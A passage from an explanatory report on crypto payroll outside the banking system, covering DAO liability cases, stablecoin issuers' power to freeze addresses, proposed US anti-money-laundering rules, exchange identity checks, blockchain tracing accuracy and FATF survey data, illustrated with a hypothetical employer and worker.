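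Critics have warned for years that AI personhood would let companies shift blame onto their software. Brensing answers that the holding company would retain formal liability, and that courts can already hold the people behind a company liable when they use it to evade legal obligations. An injured person could start with a claim against a known company instead of working out which developer or operator was at fault.

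Like Delaware's, this plan depends on a human who can be found. The person who controls the holding company could satisfy a bank and sign its forms, so the operating company would have little need to avoid banks. The plan's weakness, like that of Dana's agency in its second year, is that a person with a veto may stop using it. Brensing acknowledges that responsibility becomes a formality once a human no longer makes the real decisions.

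### DAOs with no legal wrapper

American law generally treats two or more people who run a business together for profit as a general partnership, even if they filed no papers and did not mean to create one. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Since 2022, three cases in California's federal courts have tested how these and related rules apply to DAOs.

The bZx protocol let people lend and borrow crypto. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into giving up secret keys and stole about $55 million. Users who lost money sued for negligence, and in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) the court let the main claim proceed. It found that the plaintiffs had plausibly described a general partnership whose partners were the people and firms holding the DAO's governance tokens, which carried voting rights.

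The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued the same business's DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading. The founders had transferred control of the protocol to the DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and according to the CFTC they told members that this would protect it from enforcement. The agency served the lawsuit through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum, and the judge also had it serve the two founders as token holders.

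The court held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, which the CFTC could sue under the DAO's own name. Nobody defended the DAO, so the agency won by default in June 2023. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close. The judgment was against the DAO and did not require individual voters to pay.

The third case concerned Lido, a DAO whose software pools customers' Ether to earn rewards. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the court let the investor pursue the claim that Lido was a general partnership. It also let the investor proceed against three of the firms as partners, because they had allegedly helped run the DAO, but dismissed a fourth firm whose role was less clear.

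The bZx and Lido rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they did not establish that any token holder owed money. But they show that going without a legal wrapper can expose a DAO's wealthier members to lawsuits, which is a large part of why DAOs form LLCs and DUNAs.

Workers could benefit if token holders are liable for an unwrapped DAO's debts. If such a DAO failed to pay a translator, the translator might sue an investment firm that had voted with the DAO's tokens, whereas members of a DUNA are generally protected from such claims. But an unwrapped DAO that pays people partly in governance tokens may also be making them partners. If the translator had accepted those tokens and voted with them, other creditors could argue that the translator was liable for the DAO's debts too.

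None of these cases would turn an AI system on its own into a legal person. A partnership needs at least two persons and an association needs members, so a program that controls a wallet and has nobody directing it is neither. An unpaid worker would still have to find a person or company behind the program to sue.

### DAO companies abroad

Some other countries offer DAOs a legal form but still require identified people. A 2022 Marshall Islands law lets a DAO register as an LLC and lets smart contracts manage it. The company needs a local registered agent, and identity checks generally cover the people who form it and anyone with at least a quarter of the voting rights. Small token holders can therefore stay anonymous, much as a company's small owners can under the 25 percent threshold at an American bank.

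The Cayman Islands allow something closer to Bayern's memberless company. Under a 2017 law, a foundation company can continue without members, and many DAOs have used one to sign contracts and hold property. It must still have directors, a supervisor once it has no members, and a secretary licensed to provide company services in the islands. The secretary must follow anti-money-laundering rules, so a DAO must identify the people behind it to a regulated firm before it can set up a foundation company.

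## The stablecoin issuer's power to freeze wages

Unlike banknotes, USDC and USDT can be frozen remotely. Their issuers, Circle and Tether, can each stop any address from moving its tokens, including a self-hosted wallet whose owner has never dealt with either company. An employer that gives up its bank account to pay in these stablecoins still depends on a company that can halt its payroll.

### How an issuer blocks an address

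A wallet holds a secret key, not the tokens themselves. The stablecoin's smart contract records how many tokens belong to each address. When an employer pays a worker, the contract lowers the employer's balance and raises the worker's. The employer's key only authorizes the transfer request, which the contract can reject.

*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed in April by FinCEN and the US sanctions agency, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), describes how issuers can freeze tokens. An issuer can bar an address from using the token's contract, so the holder can no longer transfer or redeem the tokens there. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens, which permanently removes them from circulation, and issue the same number to a different address, for instance to repay victims of a crime.

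On Ethereum, USDC's contract prevents transfers to and from a blocked address, while USDT's prevents only outgoing transfers. Customers could therefore keep paying invoices into an employer's blocked USDT wallet, but the employer could not spend the money.

### One freeze, from request to payday

Suppose the employer with 1,000 contractors keeps 4.5 million USDC, enough for three months' pay, in a self-hosted wallet. One of its customers has paid a $100,000 invoice with tokens stolen from fraud victims. Federal investigators trace the tokens on the public blockchain to the employer's wallet. They don't know whose wallet it is, but they can ask a judge for a seizure warrant that identifies the wallet by its address, and serve the warrant on Circle. Such warrants often set a deadline for the issuer to respond, according to FinCEN and OFAC.

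Circle checks the warrant and sends a transaction that adds the address to the contract's blocklist. The freeze takes effect once the network confirms the transaction, usually within seconds or minutes. On payday the employer's software signs 1,000 transfers, and the contract rejects all of them. Because the contract blocks whole addresses, the employer cannot use any of the 4.5 million USDC still in its wallet, although only $100,000 came from the fraud.

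Contractors keep the wages they received last month because their own addresses now hold those tokens. Circle would have to block each address separately, which a court could order if investigators traced stolen money to them. Wages due but unpaid are frozen. If the employer runs payroll through a smart contract and the issuer blocks that contract's address, workers also lose access to pay they have earned but not withdrawn. They can still claim it from the employer, which must find the money elsewhere.

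A court may later order the issuer to burn the tokens and issue replacements to a wallet the government controls. FinCEN and OFAC report that federal courts issue such orders "with some regularity".

The government can begin a forfeiture case without identifying the owner because it can sue the tokens themselves, as in *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, from June 2025. Anyone who wants the property back must file a signed claim stating who they are and what interest they have in it. An organization with no human in charge could therefore lose its payroll before anyone worked out who ran it, and would then need someone to sign the claim.

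### How often Tether and Circle freeze tokens

Tether freezes far more money than Circle. AMLBot, which sells blockchain compliance tools, counted about $3.3 billion in USDT frozen at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, and about $109 million in USDC at 372 addresses. Tether froze between six and seven addresses a day, while Circle froze about one every three days. The average frozen address held roughly $450,000 in USDT or $290,000 in USDC. Either amount is less than a third of the example employer's monthly payroll.

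USDT is larger than USDC, but not nearly 30 times larger, so much of the difference probably comes from policy. Tether often acts on a request from police, while Circle generally waits for a sanctions listing or a legal order. Tens of millions of addresses hold USDT, so either company is unlikely to freeze the wallet of an employer with no link to crime.

Public court cases give some idea of the largest amounts. In the 2025 case, prosecutors tied $225.3 million to investment scams. The money had moved through a network that had made hundreds of thousands of transactions. FinCEN and OFAC also cite a $61 million seizure announced in February 2026 and several seizures of less than $10 million. From January 2015 to November 2025, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property that named a specific stablecoin, though these reports come from exchanges and other firms as well as from issuers.

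Critics have accused both companies of acting too slowly. AMLBot reported in 2025 that Tether needs several key holders to approve a block, and that one block took 44 minutes from the first step to the last. By its count, the owners of targeted wallets had moved about $78 million during such delays since 2017. Circle has been slow to decide to act. In 2024 the investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle had taken more than four months longer than other issuers to block addresses linked to North Korean hackers.

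Others object that the companies freeze too readily. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' crypto to hide where it came from, and Circle promptly blocked the listed addresses. Tether declined to do so without a request from law enforcement. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the service's unchangeable smart contracts, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That year a Texas company sued Tether over about $44.7 million in USDT that Tether had frozen at the request of the Bulgarian police, who had allegedly bypassed the proper legal procedure.

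An employer that holds USDT therefore runs a greater risk of a freeze that no judge has reviewed. A USDC freeze is more likely to rest on a court order or sanctions listing that the employer can challenge, although a successful challenge can take years, as in the Tornado Cash case.

### Which holders an issuer must identify

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 treats licensed US stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Two proposed rules set out what that would mean for token holders. The April proposal covers money laundering, sanctions and freezing. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), published in June with four banking regulators, covers identity checks.

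Both proposals distinguish a primary market from a secondary one. In the primary market, the issuer deals directly with someone, for example by selling or redeeming tokens. The secondary market is everything else, and the issuer is involved in it only through its smart contract. An employer that buys USDC from Circle is in the primary market. Its transfers to workers and the workers' sales of those tokens on an exchange are in the secondary market.

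Under the proposed rule described in American Banker's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026), issuers would have to identify only their primary-market customers. Before opening an account for a company, an issuer would collect the same details a bank does, plus the company's date of formation. A post office box or virtual office would not count as a physical address, which could be awkward for a DAO with no premises. The issuer would keep the identification records for five years after the account closed.

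The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that issuers would also have to verify a company's beneficial owners, as banks do. An organization that cannot pass a bank's control test would therefore fail the issuer's too. If a group is not a legal person, FinCEN would treat the individual who opens the account as the customer. FinCEN's example is a civic club, but the same rule would probably apply to a DAO without a legal wrapper.

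Owning tokens would not by itself make someone a customer, so Circle could process a payroll of 1,000 contractors without having to learn their names. But a contractor who redeemed tokens directly with Circle could become a customer, and FinCEN has asked whether the rule should address that situation more clearly.

| Issuer's duty under the proposals | Employer that buys from or redeems with the issuer | Employer or worker that only holds and transfers tokens |
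|---|---|---|
| Verify identity, and a company's beneficial owners | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No, but the issuer may report voluntarily |
| Block transfers that violate sanctions | Yes | Yes |
| Obey lawful orders to freeze or burn tokens | Yes | Yes |

### Why the power to block reaches further

A stablecoin issuer can block tokens at an address without knowing who holds them. A transfer between two wallets gives the issuer the addresses and the amount, but no name or passport number. FinCEN and the banking regulators concluded that a duty to identify every holder would be "nearly impossible" to carry out and could "cripple the industry".

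FinCEN and OFAC gave a similar reason for not requiring reports on suspicious secondary-market transfers. Issuers would have to monitor transfers worldwide, and might send the government many nearly empty reports to protect themselves from criticism. But a power to block only direct customers' transfers would achieve little, because issuers have few direct customers, mostly large institutions, and FinCEN believes most crime involving stablecoins happens in the secondary market.

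This leaves issuers with no duty to identify people in the part of the market where FinCEN sees the most crime. Someone else, usually an investigator or an exchange, has to connect an address to a person. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes the resulting argument over who should check identities once tokens are circulating. Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) reports that a further Treasury proposal in August would extend liability under the act to exchanges.

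The April proposal would have issuers act when another law or an order required it, rather than decide for themselves whether a transfer is illegal. Issuers would have no duty to look for unpaid payroll tax. An employer could not lose its tokens under these rules merely because it had no human in charge, since a court or agency would have to act first.

Sanctions rules are stricter, because an issuer can be liable for a violation it didn't know about. In FinCEN and OFAC's view, an issuer controls its tokens through the smart contract wherever they are, so it must block any that a sanctioned person trades. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it is unclear how an issuer would recognize a sanctioned person using an address not on OFAC's list. An issuer that fears a penalty might block a wallet on weak evidence, and a payer that cannot show who runs it would have trouble clearing itself.

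Unpaid workers might be able to use the same power. The April proposal recognizes that both state and federal courts may order an issuer to block tokens. A translator who won a judgment for unpaid wages could ask a court to freeze the employer's wallet before the money was gone. The proposal does not discuss wage claims, and a court might reserve such a drastic measure for fraud.

### Which rules are final

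The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, has finished its main stablecoin rule. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, and takes effect with the GENIUS Act on January 18, 2027. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve vice chair, told House lawmakers that the Fed would struggle to finish its part by that date, according to CoinLab's *Fed's Bowman* (2026).

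Neither the April proposal nor the June one was final in early December 2026. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects the customer-identification rule in 2027, and expects it to cover roughly 50 issuers at first and give them 12 months to comply. The April proposal also provides for a 12-month delay, so issuers may not have to follow either rule until 2028.

Issuers can still freeze employers' tokens in the meantime. US issuers already have to obey sanctions law and court orders, and FinCEN regulates them as money transmitters. The new rules would mainly require every licensed issuer to be technically able to block tokens, as Circle and Tether have done for years.

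The rules for USDT are less settled. Its issuer, Tether, is based in El Salvador, and only a company formed in the United States can hold the act's main type of license. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a foreign issuer must be able to comply with lawful orders, but FinCEN is still asking which other duties should apply to foreign issuers.

### Tokens that no issuer can freeze

Bitcoin and Ether have no issuer, so no company can block an address that holds them. Both are easy to sell in large amounts, but their unstable prices make them risky for payroll. CoinLab listed bitcoin at $60,290 in early December 2026, less than half its peak of about $126,000 in October 2025. If the example employer had put a year's payroll of $18 million into bitcoin at the peak, it would have about $8.6 million left, less than six months' pay.

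The employer could protect its workers by setting wages in dollars and sending whatever amount of bitcoin was worth $1,500 on payday. Workers who sold at once would face little price risk. The employer would still bear the price risk on its reserves, and a fall in the market could leave it unable to pay.

Some stablecoins try to hold a dollar value without a company that keeps dollars in reserve. In a common design, a user locks Ether worth perhaps $150 in a smart contract to create 100 tokens, and the contract sells the Ether if its value falls too far. At that ratio, an employer would have to lock up $2.25 million of Ether to create a $1.5 million payroll. Other designs have used less collateral and done worse. TerraUSD, which relied on a companion token to support its price, lost almost all its value within days in May 2022.

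Even a well-backed token may depend indirectly on an issuer. DAI, the best-known stablecoin of this kind, fell to about 90 cents in March 2023 because much of its reserves was in USDC, which had also lost value. Circle could also have frozen those reserves. LUSD avoids this problem by accepting only Ether as collateral and using contracts that nobody can change. But its market is tiny, so workers on a large payroll could move the price when they sold.

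Becoming a licensed issuer would not solve the problem for an employer. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), each issuer would need a named individual in the United States to run its anti-money-laundering program and the ability to freeze its own tokens.

Workers show little demand for alternatives to USDC and USDT. In Pantera's survey of the crypto industry, other tokens made up less than 9 percent of crypto salaries in 2024. Those respondents were probably more comfortable with unusual tokens than most workers are. A payer that insisted on a token no issuer could freeze would probably have to offer higher wages to make up for the extra risk and the trouble of selling it.

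## Turning stablecoins into ordinary money

Few landlords accept USDC, so most workers who receive stablecoins must exchange at least part of their pay for local currency. Many use a regulated exchange, which must identify its customers. The exchange may also ask workers to explain their income, so an employer that has never dealt with a bank can still attract a financial firm's attention.

### A worker cashes out

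Marta, one of the 1,000 contractors in the earlier example, translates documents from her home in Portugal. On payday she receives 1,500 USDC in a self-hosted wallet, and she wants euros in her bank account. Since July 1, 2026, firms have needed authorization to provide crypto services in the EU, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA advisory note on money laundering risks as MiCA transitional period ends* (2026). Marta therefore opens an account at an authorized exchange.

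The exchange checks her identity document, records her address and screens her name against sanctions lists. FATF expects regulated firms to collect customer information and screen for sanctions whenever they exchange stablecoins for ordinary money. The exchange also knows which bank account receives the euros.

Marta then transfers her tokens to the exchange, whose software checks the sending address, and often the addresses that paid it, against a database of wallets connected with thefts, sanctions or illegal markets. In a Singapore case that FATF describes, a payment company found that two wallets it held had received USDT worth $5.9 million and $250,000 from the same outside wallet, which had itself received $200,000 from a wallet connected with terrorist financing. A similar search would trace Marta's tokens to her employer's treasury in one step, but it wouldn't flag her transfer unless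 somebody had already linked the treasury to a crime.

The exchange may also ask where the money came from. The European Union requires providers to assess the risk of transfers to and from self-hosted wallets and to take at least one measure in response, such as verifying who is at the other end, asking for more information about the origin and destination of the tokens, or monitoring the customer's transfers more closely. Marta could answer with a contract or her invoices. If she has neither, the exchange may refuse to convert the tokens, close her account or report her to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions. Marta would then be unable to pay her rent, but her employer would not lose an account because it has none at the exchange.

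National tax authorities may also scrutinize the money. Transparency International EU's *European Union's legislative framework on virtual assets* (2026) describes a mechanism that helps them detect crypto income and capital gains across borders.

### What the exchange learns about the employer

These checks identify only Marta, because she is the exchange's customer. The exchange normally has no duty to find out who owns or controls the business that paid her, but a bank that opened an account for that business would have to ask.

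The Travel Rule, which FATF extended from bank transfers to crypto, is the rule most likely to reveal the employer's name. It requires a provider to obtain and keep the names of the sender and recipient, and to pass them to the next provider with the transfer. FATF also expects a provider to collect both parties' details when one end of the transfer is a self-hosted wallet. Since no second provider can supply them, the provider relies largely on what its own customer tells it.

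| Where the tokens come from | Whom the exchange records as the sender | Who has checked that name |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's account at another regulated provider | The employer | The other provider |
| The employer's account at the same exchange | The employer | The exchange |
| The employer's self-hosted wallet | Whoever Marta says it is | Possibly nobody |
| Marta's own self-hosted wallet | Marta | The exchange |

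Marta's wages belong in the last row. She is both sender and recipient, and her employer appears only as an address one transfer earlier. If the employer paid her exchange account directly, the exchange would have a stronger reason to ask who the employer was, and might decide to verify the answer. Some providers would refuse the payment. FATF reports that the measures regulators in Singapore expect from providers include accepting only transfers between a customer's own accounts and wallets.

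The Travel Rule therefore works best on employers that a regulated firm has already identified. An employer with a self-hosted treasury is more likely to be identified through the public record of its payments.

### One treasury on a public ledger

If the employer pays all 1,000 workers from a single address for a year, anyone with an internet connection can see 12,000 transfers of 1,500 USDC, made on the same day each month and totaling $18 million. They can also see the treasury's balance and work out how many more paydays it can cover. When an address stops receiving money, they can guess that someone has left. If pay varies, they can see each rate and perhaps departmental budgets, as *PASS* (2026), a proposal for more private blockchain wallets, warns. The blockchain does not record anyone's name, employer or country.

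An analyst who wants those details can follow the tokens forward. Exchanges commonly give each customer a deposit address and collect the deposits in a few large wallets, which tracing companies learn to recognize. The analyst might find that 700 of the workers send their pay to five exchanges but cannot see the customers' names, which police can request from the exchanges. FATF recommends tracing tokens to such exit points because investigators have no company to question about a self-hosted wallet.

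The analyst can also trace the treasury's tokens back to their source. If the employer bought them, the trail leads to an issuer or exchange that has probably identified the employer. If the employer earned them, they came from customers, who know what they bought and may have a contract or an invoice. Investigators can question those customers even if the employer has never opened an account anywhere.

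### How analysts group addresses

An employer with several treasury addresses is harder to trace, so analysts try to work out which addresses have the same owner. On Bitcoin, one payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender needs the key to each of them. If addresses A and B fund one payment and B and C fund another, the same person probably controls all three. This inference can fail when several people combine their payments in one transaction.

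On Ethereum and Tron, where much stablecoin payroll takes place, an ordinary transfer comes from a single address, so that method doesn't work directly. Researchers have developed others, according to the literature review in *AMLBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on money laundering investigations. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) links the addresses of people who use the same key on more than one blockchain. If analysts have grouped someone's Bitcoin addresses and those keys also control Ethereum addresses, the Ethereum addresses belong in the same group. The method sorted 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 groups, about eight in each, and 305,019 Tron addresses into 19,242 groups, about 16 in each. It doesn't work on an employer that has never reused a key.

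Payroll payments can reveal links between wallets. If 1,000 addresses each receive $1,500 from one wallet in March and the same amount from a different wallet in April, both wallets almost certainly pay the same workforce. But they don't necessarily belong to the employer. A payroll platform that pays the staff of 50 small firms from one wallet could look like a single large employer, and only the platform's records would show which firm employed whom.

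### How one worker's answer exposes the payer

After six months, Marta's exchange notices that she converts each deposit at once and withdraws all the euros. FATF lists two relevant warning signs: converting recently deposited stablecoins into a significant total of ordinary money, and sending a large sum within a short time to many recipients with no apparent connection to the sender. Someone living on wages may well do the first, and an employer can do the second on payday, so an honest payroll can also attract questions.

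When the exchange asks Marta about the deposits, she sends an invoice that names the business she works for. The exchange can now link that name to the treasury address, which the blockchain already connects to the other 999 workers, even though none of them has said anything. If 150 of them use the same exchange, it can compare their explanations with Marta's. If it finds the arrangement suspicious, it can report the payer's name, the treasury's address and the identities of 150 workers to the authorities.

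The chance that at least one worker names the payer to an exchange rises quickly with the number of workers. If each of *n* workers independently has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the overall chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 1,000, an employer of 50 people has about a 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, and an employer of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. With *p* at one in 100, the figures are about 40 percent and more than 99.9 percent. Nobody has measured *p*, but it would probably exceed one in 100 at an exchange that routinely asked about the source of funds.

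If Marta knows her employer only as a user name and a wallet address, asking her tells the exchange little that it could not already see. If no human is in charge of the organization, there might be nobody to expose. The exchange could still refuse money that it cannot explain and turn away all 150 of its customers on this payroll. Part of the employer's workforce would then lose access to local currency, but nobody would have found out who ran the employer.

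A case that India's financial intelligence unit gave FATF shows how such an inquiry can develop. An Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who logged in from Southeast Asia and used their accounts only to deposit USDT, sell it immediately and withdraw the rupees to their bank accounts. Their phones were switched off or unreachable, but after repeated attempts the exchange contacted 21 of them through a messaging service. The 21 were in various parts of Southeast Asia and had jobs such as construction and restaurant work. Several customers had logged in from the same device.

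The investigators concluded that Indians working in scam centers, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their pay home through a payment company. Location data placed 241 users in or near known scam compounds in Cambodia and also revealed new compounds. Six users appeared on a list of Indian travelers who had failed to return. In October 2025 India's financial intelligence unit took action against the company, which was operating illegally in India, and its service there was blocked.

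The scam centers had paid these workers in cash, in Thai baht or dollars, so this was not a stablecoin payroll. But the workers' accounts looked much like Marta's, with tokens coming in and local money going straight out. Besides the customers' answers, the exchange used login locations and shared devices to help determine where they worked, and that evidence does not appear on a blockchain.

### How accurate the tracing is

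For years, courts and the public had little evidence of how often tracing software was wrong. In 2023 the head of investigations at Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, testified in a US money laundering case that she could not provide statistical error rates for its software, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). The defense called the software "a black box algorithm". Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that the court admitted the tracing evidence anyway. The trial ended in guilty verdicts.

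Better evidence came from Delft University of Technology. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with data from three illegal services seized by police, which showed which addresses belonged to each service. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) reports that Chainalysis had identified 25 percent of the addresses of a service built to hide where money came from, and 79 and 95 percent of those of two online black markets. The false-positive rates were between 0.01 and 0.15 percent.

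An address that the software attributes to a service is therefore very likely to belong to it, but the software can miss most of a service's addresses. If an employer had 20 treasury wallets, the software would find five of them at the lowest detection rate and 19 at the highest. Finding five could be enough to expose the employer if all 20 wallets paid the same people. Marrinan argues that the detection rates are low because the companies focus on police work, and evidence in court has to meet a high standard. The companies also share information with investigators that they do not show in their software.

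Lubbertsen and colleagues studied only three criminal services, none of which was a payroll. They found that coverage changed over time, and adding a second tracing company's data showed that the results were hard to generalize. A payroll is probably easier to recognize than a service designed to hide its payments, because it sends similar amounts to the same people on a schedule. But recognizing a payroll doesn't identify the employer, and a new treasury remains unnamed in the tracing software until someone labels it.

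The false-positive rates also don't measure how often exchanges question innocent customers. Even if every label in the database is correct, an exchange may stop a deposit because of a wallet two or three transfers back. This can happen to a worker if one of the employer's customers paid with stolen tokens. FATF warns that tracing tools have trouble with sophisticated concealment, that companies use different methods, and that interpreting the results takes skill. It recommends combining several tools with ordinary detective work.

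### The gap between self-hosted wallets

The exchange sees Marta's wages only because she sends them there. The payment passed from one self-hosted wallet to another, and FATF's March 2026 report on stablecoins calls such transfers a "key vulnerability". The international standards place duties on intermediaries, not on individuals, so when there is no intermediary, no company has to check identities, pass on names or report a suspicious payment. An exchange may also be unlikely to notice a problem if the tokens have been through many self-hosted wallets before they reach one of its customers.

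Chainalysis estimated that illicit crypto transactions totaled $154 billion in 2025, with about $129 billion of that in stablecoins. FATF, which cited the estimate, said a significant proportion of illicit stablecoin transactions passed through self-hosted wallets, but it gave no figure. FATF had earlier tried to measure direct transfers between people, but the data from different companies differed too much for a reliable estimate.

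One way to close the gap is an allow-list, a list of approved wallets written into the stablecoin's smart contract. The contract rejects transfers to or from any other wallet. A Swiss financial firm plans a franc stablecoin that would work this way, with banks and crypto service providers first identifying each wallet's holder. Marta's employer would have to identify itself before it could pay anyone in that token. FATF notes that issuers more often block particular addresses after a problem appears, and that an allow-list may drive away people who want privacy.

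Most other measures apply to the companies that transfer funds to and from self-hosted wallets. Some exchanges limit how much customers can send to these wallets or verify who owns them, and some governments refuse to license platforms that allow such transfers. These measures make it harder to move funds between an exchange and a self-hosted wallet, but they do not affect payments between two self-hosted wallets.

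### How many countries apply the rules

For its yearly update, published in July, FATF (2026) surveyed governments about their crypto rules, and 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in its global network replied. Not every government received every question, so the totals vary by question.

| Result of the 2026 survey | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allow crypto and crypto service providers | 95 of 144 | 66% |
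| Ban them fully or partly | 33 of 144 | 23% |
| Have licensed or registered at least one provider | 76 of 130 | 58% |
| Have passed a Travel Rule law | 91 of 109 | 83% |
| Have a Travel Rule law and have taken supervisory or enforcement action under it | 36 of 91 | 40% |
| Rate direct transfers between people as high risk | 58 of 66 | 88% |
| Collect and assess data on those transfers | 31 of 133 | 23% |

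The share with a Travel Rule law rose from 73 percent in 2025, and another 11 jurisdictions were working on one. But the 91 jurisdictions with a law make up only 44 percent of the whole network. Some of the rest ban crypto businesses and would have less use for such a law. FATF assumes that jurisdictions that did not reply have made no progress.

The governments' survey answers, which FATF did not verify, are also more favorable than the findings of outside assessors. In FATF's formal assessments, 43 of 149 jurisdictions fully or mostly met the standard for preventive measures, which include the Travel Rule. Only one jurisdiction fully complied with the crypto standard as a whole. Some of those assessments predate recent laws, so actual compliance probably lies between the survey and assessment results.

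Uneven enforcement matters for a payroll that covers many countries. Marta's exchange checks its customers carefully, but a colleague elsewhere may use one that barely does. FATF describes offshore providers that serve customers in countries where they have no license, and some that open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as individuals. The licensed exchange then doesn't know who the worker or the employer is. Of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules, 39 require some offshore providers to register as well as local ones. Governments have also removed providers' apps from app stores and cut off their access to local banks.

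An exchange with weak checks in one country doesn't protect the employer from a strict exchange in another. The same treasury pays all 1,000 workers, so one worker's answer to an exchange in Portugal can expose the employer, even if the other 999 live in countries where exchanges don't ask about the payments.

### Europe's limits on anonymous accounts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will tighten the rules for crypto service providers in July 2027. According to Digital Watch's *EU introduces updated crypto anti-money laundering framework for 2027*, providers will not be allowed to offer anonymous accounts or support cryptocurrencies designed for privacy, and they will have to check the identity of customers who make occasional transactions of €1,000 or more. At recent exchange rates, a one-off conversion of Marta's wages would meet that threshold.

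Marta will notice little difference, because her exchange has already identified her. The rules do not ban self-hosted wallets or require identity checks on transfers between them. An employer in the EU could still pay her from its own wallet without identifying itself to a financial firm, although it would have to comply with labor and tax law.

Later rules may go further. The European Union's law on crypto transfers required the European Commission to assess the risks of self-hosted wallets by July 2026. By June 30, 2027, the Commission must also report on how people use them and whether new measures are necessary. It must consider imposing duties on the makers of wallet software and devices, and the "limitation, control or prohibition" of transfers involving self-hosted wallets. A ban on such transfers at exchanges would cut Marta off from her usual way of getting euros. A ban on transfers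 between two private wallets would be much harder to enforce, since no company handles the payment.

### Spending the tokens or selling them to other people

Marta would not need an exchange if she could buy everything with USDC. FATF has watched for this since before its March report, because its rules depend on people eventually returning to regulated firms. It found cases of criminals and sanctioned groups avoiding those firms, including North Korean entities that used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper. But it had little data on how often ordinary people buy goods and services with stablecoins. It also cited a European Systemic Risk Board analysis suggesting that trading in other cryptocurrencies, rather than payments, drives the size of the stablecoin market.

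Spending tokens often moves the conversion to someone else instead of removing it. If Marta's grocer accepts USDC, the grocer still needs euros for wages, suppliers and taxes, and may have to explain the tokens to an exchange. A card that draws on a stablecoin balance also leaves the conversion to someone else. The shop receives ordinary money, and the card company has usually checked the cardholder's identity, as payroll platforms that offer such cards do.

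Direct payments also reveal more than card payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in retail payments, points out that card companies keep their records private, while a public blockchain broadcasts each payment. A grocer who receives USDC from Marta's wallet can look up her balance, her monthly pay and the address that sent it. The survey concludes that widespread use in shops may depend on better privacy technology.

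Workers can also sell tokens to other people for cash or a bank transfer. This is easier where many residents want dollars. FATF notes that people in countries with weak or unstable currencies use stablecoins to protect their savings. FATF also calls unlicensed brokers and informal trading a "critical loophole", because they can turn tokens into money without an identity check. Workers who sell this way risk fraud, a poor price or being paid with stolen money, and they have no company to complain to.

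Such a market would have to be fairly large to support a whole payroll. If the 1,000 workers spent a fifth of their wages directly, they would still have $1.2 million to sell every month, or 4,800 sales at $250 each. Buyers who paid by bank transfer would leave a record at the workers' banks, and banks monitor regular payments from strangers. The buyers might later take the tokens to an exchange and have to explain where they got them.

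The options differ by country, but the available evidence describes the rules better than the amounts people spend.

| Place | Rule or practice | Effect on a worker with stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| China | Prohibits stablecoin activities, and the central bank monitors blockchains for them | No lawful exchange |
| EU | No mandatory identity checks between self-hosted wallets | Can trade directly, but an exchange will ask questions |
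| Singapore | Extra checks when a provider's customer uses a self-hosted wallet | Must usually prove ownership of the wallet |
| India | Exchanges look into unusual patterns of cashing out | May have to explain regular conversions |

According to FATF, 33 jurisdictions have full or partial bans on crypto, and these bans are more common in the Middle East and North Africa than elsewhere. Twenty-one of the jurisdictions ban all crypto activity. The other 12 often allow some investment or trading but prohibit payments in crypto, which a worker would need to pay expenses such as rent.

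Figures on actual spending are scarce because fewer than a quarter of the governments surveyed collect data on direct transfers between people. The payroll platform Rise has figures for workers in India, but they don't show whether workers who withdrew tokens to a wallet later spent them, saved them or sold them for rupees.

A worker who spends or sells most of their tokens privately has less to convert at an exchange, but this may not hide the employer. If Marta lived almost entirely on USDC and took only $150 a month to an exchange, the exchange could still see the address that paid her and ask whose it was.

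## Workforces already paid in crypto outside the banks

Marta's employer is hypothetical, but real organizations have paid their workers in crypto for years. Some are lawful DAOs, and others are criminal, including a ransomware group with salaried programmers and drug shops that together employed tens of thousands of people. All of them had human managers, who did much more than send tokens.

### Lawful DAOs

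People had created more than 4,000 DAOs by 2022, according to *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023). Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the workers the largest ones pay. Counting them is difficult partly because they often contract with a separate foundation or service company, as at Uniswap. A DAO with a large token treasury may therefore support people who draw ordinary salaries through a bank.

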